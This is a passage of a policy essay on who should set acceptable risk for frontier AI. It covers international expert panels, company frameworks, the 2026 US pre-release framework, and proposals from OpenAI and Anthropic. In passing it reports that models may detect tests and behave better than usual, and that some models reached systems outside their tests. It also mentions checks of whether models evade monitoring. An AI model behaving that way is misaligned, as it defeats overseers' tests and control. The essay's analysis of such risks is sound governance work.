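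The European experts can issue a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a risk across the Union. The Commission may then evaluate the model and demand access to it. In return, the experts have less freedom over their procedures. Under the European Commission's *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), they adopt their rules by simple majority, but only if their secretariat proposes the rules and agrees to them. The rules must cover voting, including the "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes if nobody objects by a deadline.

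| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the experts** | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Chair leads the experts; governments and international bodies nominate advisers | European Commission, after an open call |
| **Who settles the text** | The members | The experts, led by the chair | The experts, under rules agreed with the secretariat |
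| **How they handle disagreement** | Broad consensus; members need not endorse every point | Text may describe opposing views | Voting, including by silence |

The UN could have chosen a design closer to the IPCC's. In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an Advisory Council that could amend and approve the UN panel's report, by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. It also suggested noting dissenting opinions. No single member of a 30-member council could have blocked a report, which would have avoided the IPCC's worst problem. But any 20 members could have rewritten a finding they disliked, and the panel's authors would have lost the independence that richer countries insisted on.

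All three existing designs follow the separation model, the UN panel most closely. The UN panel's design also suits supporters of national decision-making, though mainly because governments gave neither the panel nor the Dialogue any power over states. The European panel, by contrast, has a direct link to an authority that can act.

The AI Act sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do and puts heavier duties on the more dangerous ones. Winickoff and colleagues would instead sort them by how settled the science and the values are, and match the procedure to that. The UN panel's combination of consensus reports and quick briefs is a little closer to their idea, though the panel seems to have combined them more for scheduling reasons than because of any theory.

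None of the three designs gives the general public a defined role in the assessment. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally, but the 1,500 submissions went to the Dialogue rather than the panel. According to the panel's report, safeguards against misuse may not fit local habits, as with an AI-powered scam in East Africa that uses mobile money. Someone who runs a mobile-money kiosk in Nairobi might know more about such scams than most of the panel's 40 members. Collins and Evans would include that person for the same reason as the Cumbrian farmers, who had relevant knowledge from experience.

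### What only the companies know

International assessors also depend on the companies whose products they assess. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that government experts mainly receive the test results that developers choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The panel also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI.

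Pesticide regulators also rely on company studies, but they are much better able to check them. Toxicologists have standard ways to run a rat study, and a suspicious government can buy the chemical and repeat the work. AI has few such standards. A model's training data may have included the answers to a test, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Some promising checks, such as programs that scan a model's internal workings for signs of dishonesty, require access that a company can refuse. Companies also use new versions internally before anyone else can buy them.

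A US government centre has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, as Tanner and colleagues describe, so the United States depends less on what companies choose to publish. The UN panel's mandate is to review existing research and includes no comparable arrangement. The panel may therefore be unable to assess a dangerous result that a company has not published.

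Governments could make a company pay for the assessment before it sells a model in their country, as the Cartagena Protocol lets them do for genetically modified seed, but they would still depend on the company's evidence. The European Commission's power to demand access deals with that problem more directly. Companies accept this because they want to sell to the EU's roughly 450 million people, but they might stay out of a small country that made the same demand. Small countries would do better to test models together, and the panel's report suggests regional safety institutes and coalitions that pool money, data and computing power.

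Giving outsiders more access would also affect who decides whether to accept the risk. Several leading developers now restrict the release of models that exceed risk thresholds the companies set themselves. The panel found no standard evaluation or external verification of these thresholds. A company that tests its own model against its own threshold both assesses the risk and decides whether to accept it.

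## Who decides how much risk from advanced AI is acceptable

AI companies set most of the limits that now exist on their most advanced models. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that could make existing routes to such harm easier reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published similar frameworks.

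Capability thresholds, such as those in OpenAI's framework, describe what a model can do, whereas an acceptable level of risk is normally a limit on how likely a harm may be. American nuclear regulators decided in 1986 that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to nearby residents' existing risk of sudden accidental death. Someone who thinks that limit is too high can argue for 0.01 per cent, but OpenAI's framework has no equivalent number to dispute. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend that companies first state how much risk they will accept and then work out which capabilities would exceed it. They admit that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model.

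OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announces the change and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. The risk it accepts could therefore depend partly on what its least careful competitor does.

Laws that deal with risk thresholds for advanced AI mostly let companies choose the thresholds. California's 2025 act on frontier AI requires large developers to publish theirs. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and the European Commission can challenge the explanation.

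### The American pre-release framework

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Just Security points out that the order creates no licensing system, and that the administration would have needed authority from Congress to create one.

The government soon showed that it could keep a model off the market anyway. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the order was an unpublished letter that required an export licence before any foreign person anywhere could use them. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised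 the decision for resting on no formal testing and no agreed threshold for what is too dangerous. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that federal officials had vetted.

The administration reportedly finalised the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary in name only. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what outsiders still did not know in October, including which models the framework covers and whether companies may share those models with foreign governments. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering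 the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any information about it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of dangerous capabilities could help an attacker. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, on what grounds, and how a company can appeal. Without that information, American voters cannot tell how much risk their government has accepted for them.

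Other countries have even less say. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. Foreign governments also have no known way to object when the United States allows a model to be released. Trade law at least requires countries to publish their food safety rules. South Korea lost on that point, even though it won its appeal over import restrictions on fish from around Fukushima.

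On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord specifies no common auditor or test method, and the companies will meet to set the standards.

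An auditor under this arrangement can find that a company's controls work as the company intended, but has no mandate to judge whether the company accepts too much risk. The timetable makes even this narrower job awkward. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 but to have minimum internal standards in place only by 31 January 2027.

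### A limit on how clever AI may become

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limits that all developers would share. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets out two principles: AI should not exceed human ability by more than an agreed margin, which could grow over time, and developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, Altman wrote that society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people AI may become.

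Neither Altman nor OpenAI named a procedure for society to make this decision. OpenAI's leaders had also said in 2023 that people should decide the limits of such systems democratically, The Decoder reported. OpenAI did not create a procedure for this in the three years between the two statements, while it built much more powerful models.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, recommends measuring models by their perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower scores are better. On the logarithmic version of the scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Pachocki argues that perplexity will stay informative while other tests go out of date.

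Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December that a model can improve greatly after the training stage that perplexity measures. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that GPT-4o and o1 both have a perplexity score of about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 has a better perplexity score than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower index score (137 against 149). A perplexity limit of 0.9 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through.

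Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors who work inside the company, and a delay before developers use a new model to build its successor. The evidence from those four models supports Kaplan's view that perplexity alone would make a poor limit. But both companies are arguing about how to measure capability, which is part of risk assessment. Even a perfect measure would not determine where to set the limit, because nobody can say what chance of catastrophe corresponds to a score of 0.75, or whether that chance is worth taking.

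Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the state to have more say in how much risk from advanced AI is acceptable. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out his principles for legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, they include safety thresholds, government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model may be used to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a full pause, while Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

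Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and observed that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. That is a reason to check who benefits from each rule, though a rule that helps Anthropic could still be a good one. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, instead doubts that careful work can bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and says Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

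*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over what its customers do with its models. Competing bodies could adapt faster than one regulator, but they would also have a reason to please the developers who choose between them, so Ball includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract developers. Ball concedes that some choices, such as whether to allow the free release of the most advanced models, involve "both technocracy and politics". Certifiers, like toxicologists, have technical expertise that gives them no special claim to make the political part of that choice.

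| Arrangement | Who sets the limit | The public's part | Other countries' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Each company | Can read them | Can read them |
| US pre-release framework | US officials, with companies | Cannot read it | None known |
| White House Accord | Companies | Can read the promises | None |
| OpenAI's proposal | "Society" | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Amodei's legislation | Congress and regulators | Votes for Congress | None, outside their own laws |

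### Four risks on one scale

A single limit on "AI risk" would also have to cover dangers that have little in common. Four examples fall at quite different points on the certainty-consensus continuum.

Sexual deepfakes of children are among the less disputed risks. Investigators can find the images and identify victims, and almost every government already forbids sexual images of real children. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, after users had made sexual images of real people, including minors. Some disagreement remains. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that Congress could not ban sexual images merely for appearing to show a child when no real child was involved, and Europeans are divided over scanning private messages. But an international body could set a strict standard without overriding anyone's considered view of what to protect.

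Cyberattack is a middle case, both in how well the risk can be measured and in how far governments agree about it. Testers can check whether a model breaks into a computer, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed tests in which their models reached systems outside the test. It is less clear whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, who use the same models to find and repair flaws. Governments agree that nobody should attack their hospitals, but many want to keep hacking tools for their own intelligence agencies.

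Job loss is more contested. Economists at Stanford have found weaker employment among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI, while in a 2025 study Humlum and Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. People who accept the same figures can still disagree about whether to prevent job losses or accept them in exchange for cheaper services. National governments are fairly well placed to make decisions about this risk, because each can choose its own taxes, retraining and employment law, though one country's AI may still put another's call-centre workers out of work.

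Loss of human control is among the more contested risks. The UN's scientific panel included it without estimating its likelihood, and researchers disagree about what would count as evidence. Hardly anybody wants to lose control of AI, but people disagree about what to give up to avoid it. Amodei opposes a pause partly for fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, while Casar thinks slowing down is not enough.

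### When one country accepts the risk for everyone

Peel advises starting with local decisions when risks are contested. This fails for loss of control of AI, as it does for solar geoengineering. Suppose one country allows projects with a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 100,000, and another allows 1 in 100. People in both countries then face a total risk of slightly more than 1 in 100. If the cautious country bans its own projects, it removes about a thousandth of that total.

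A country that develops risky AI also has a weak incentive to consider all the harm it could cause. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so about 96 per cent of those who would suffer from a global catastrophe live elsewhere, while American companies would keep much of the profit if the technology succeeded safely.

The risk of an honest mistake also grows with the number of governments that can act alone, a problem that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call "the unilateralist's curse". If ten governments independently judge whether a dangerous project is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 65 per cent. When any one of them can go ahead without the rest, the most optimistic government in effect decides for the others.

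According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the American pre-release framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, and relies on developers' cooperation, which Chinese laboratories are unlikely to offer. A strict American limit might therefore move some of the danger abroad instead of removing it.

National rules are still worth having. One country can try out audits or incident reports and others can copy what works, as happened when several countries restricted CFC spray cans before there was a treaty. A few countries can also influence AI development abroad because the supply of advanced chips depends on them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips are made in Taiwan. National measures can help countries move towards a shared limit on loss-of-control risk, but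 they cannot replace one.

### How much evidence before acting?

Governments that wanted a shared limit on risk would still have to decide how much proof to demand. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), a group of 20 mostly American academics, argue in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should produce more evidence. They want governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards, make companies disclose more, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. They also think governments must first settle what counts as credible evidence, because standards differ between fields.

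Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Companies choose which results to publish. Researchers find it easier to study harms that are measurable and have happened before, so the evidence for an unprecedented danger will always look weak. The tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s tried to delay regulation by calling for more evidence.

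The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Casper and his co-authors list 15 aims for regulation, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Most of these would help governments learn more, and Bommasani and colleagues would support many of them. The papers disagree mainly about what a government should do while it is still learning, and who should bear the burden of proof during that time.

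Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. A reporting rule that costs $100 million a year is worth the money if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points. A ban that costs $500 billion a year would have to lower it by more than 50 percentage points. The ban therefore needs far stronger evidence, and a politician who demands the same proof for both is making a value judgment, much as the judges did in the beef hormone dispute.

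That calculation treats the catastrophe as a sum of money, which makes little sense if humanity might not recover. People who fear an irreversible loss of control will accept weaker evidence for a costly measure than people who think the danger far-fetched. Amodei also admits in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that good rules were hard to design before AI's radical effects had appeared. A rule written too early may regulate the wrong thing. Tech Policy Press gives the example of limits on computing power, which developers can get round by improving a model cheaply after its main training. The best early rules therefore cost little, are easy to change, and produce information officials will need for the next ones.

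### What people want

The best international evidence on public preferences comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied whether the proposals aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international, so that they could measure how much each feature affected people's choices.

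People's strongest preference was for proposals that aimed at safety, which they chose about 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation. This gap understates the preference because the two proposals in a pair often had the same aim. When the aims differed, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time. Their preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong.

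Those weaker preferences also varied between countries. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. People in five countries preferred international rules, but the Chinese preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most to an international limit. Richer, better-educated people in senior jobs also put less weight on safety than others, so officials may underestimate how cautious the public is.

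An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought it was developing too fast.

A regulator cannot tell from these findings what level of risk people would accept. Lundgren and Tallberg did not attach a downside to safety, and a respondent who chose it might choose differently if it delayed a cancer drug by five years. Someone who answers "too fast" could want a six-week delay or a ban.

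Longer public discussions could in principle fill the gap, but the main examples dealt with questions other than acceptable risk. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later used one of the project's principles, on respect for disability rights, for its Claude 3 models. This is a rare case of public input changing a product, though Anthropic chose which principle to keep.

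In 2024 the Belgian government convened 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to write a vision for AI in Europe. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March, before the panel had finished, so the panel's advice came too late to affect the law. Neither the panel nor the Parliament had to say how large a chance of catastrophe it would accept in return for AI's benefits. A citizens' assembly could consider that question if experts gave it the full range of their estimates and someone in power had promised to respond.

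### Who would certify consensus and consent?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

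The statement gives scientists and the public a veto each, which avoids the mistake of letting either group answer the other's question. But it does not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met, and without a body to decide this, a conditional ban could become permanent.

The UN panel is the obvious body to certify scientific consensus, because it already describes evidence without recommending policy. It could report that experts agree on safety and leave governments to lift the ban. But the experts would have to agree about a system nobody has built. Tests on weaker models might not apply to it, and the people who know those models best often work for companies that want to go ahead. The panel would also have to define "broad" consensus. If 36 of its 40 members were satisfied and the other four expected disaster, a minister would want to know the four members' reasons before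 relying on the majority.

Public buy-in is harder to certify. The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults in which 64 per cent said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. A poll can support a ban, but it would be a weak basis for lifting one, because answers depend on how the questions are worded and change with the news. A referendum in one country could not show whether people in other countries agree.

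The Montreal Protocol suggests a workable alternative. It took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's use of the controlled substances, had ratified it. Governments could similarly agree to lift the ban once states with, say, two-thirds of the world's population had approved, each by a vote in parliament or a referendum. Authoritarian governments would approve without consulting their citizens, so the rule would measure the consent of states better than that of people. It would at least prevent the country with the leading company from deciding by itself that the world had consented.

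### Too slow, or only for the rich

In his June essay, Amodei makes the strongest case that politics cannot keep up with AI. He argues that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI may go from an amusing toy to something like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Consulting the public as well would presumably take even longer.

Citizens and legislators could settle the acceptable level of risk in advance, as with nuclear safety, and officials could then apply it to a new model in days, so the public would not have to consider every model. Some of the delays that developers now propose are also long enough for public deliberation. The Global Assembly of 2021 met for 11 weeks, which fits within Amodei's possible wait of 60 to 90 days. Its organisers needed months to prepare, however, so an assembly would need members who were already recruited, trained and available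 at short notice. The need for speed does not explain the secrecy in Washington either, because officials could publish a finished framework in an afternoon.

The complaint that participation favours rich countries is mostly accurate so far. Anthropic consulted Americans, Belgium consulted its own residents, and developing countries are largely absent from the main international discussions on AI. The organisers of the global assemblies have included people from poorer countries, but they have not found a way to make a company in California respond to what the members say. A shared limit on risk would need a way to get decision-makers to respond, perhaps by requiring governments to reply publicly to the assemblies before approving a model above an agreed threshold.

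A more representative public might not be more cautious. If everyone in the world had an equal chance of being chosen by lottery, more than a third of the members would come from India and China, where Lundgren and Tallberg found the weakest preference for safety over innovation. People who need better clinics and schools may have good reasons to accept more risk from a technology that might provide them, and campaigners who want the world consulted would have to accept that answer.
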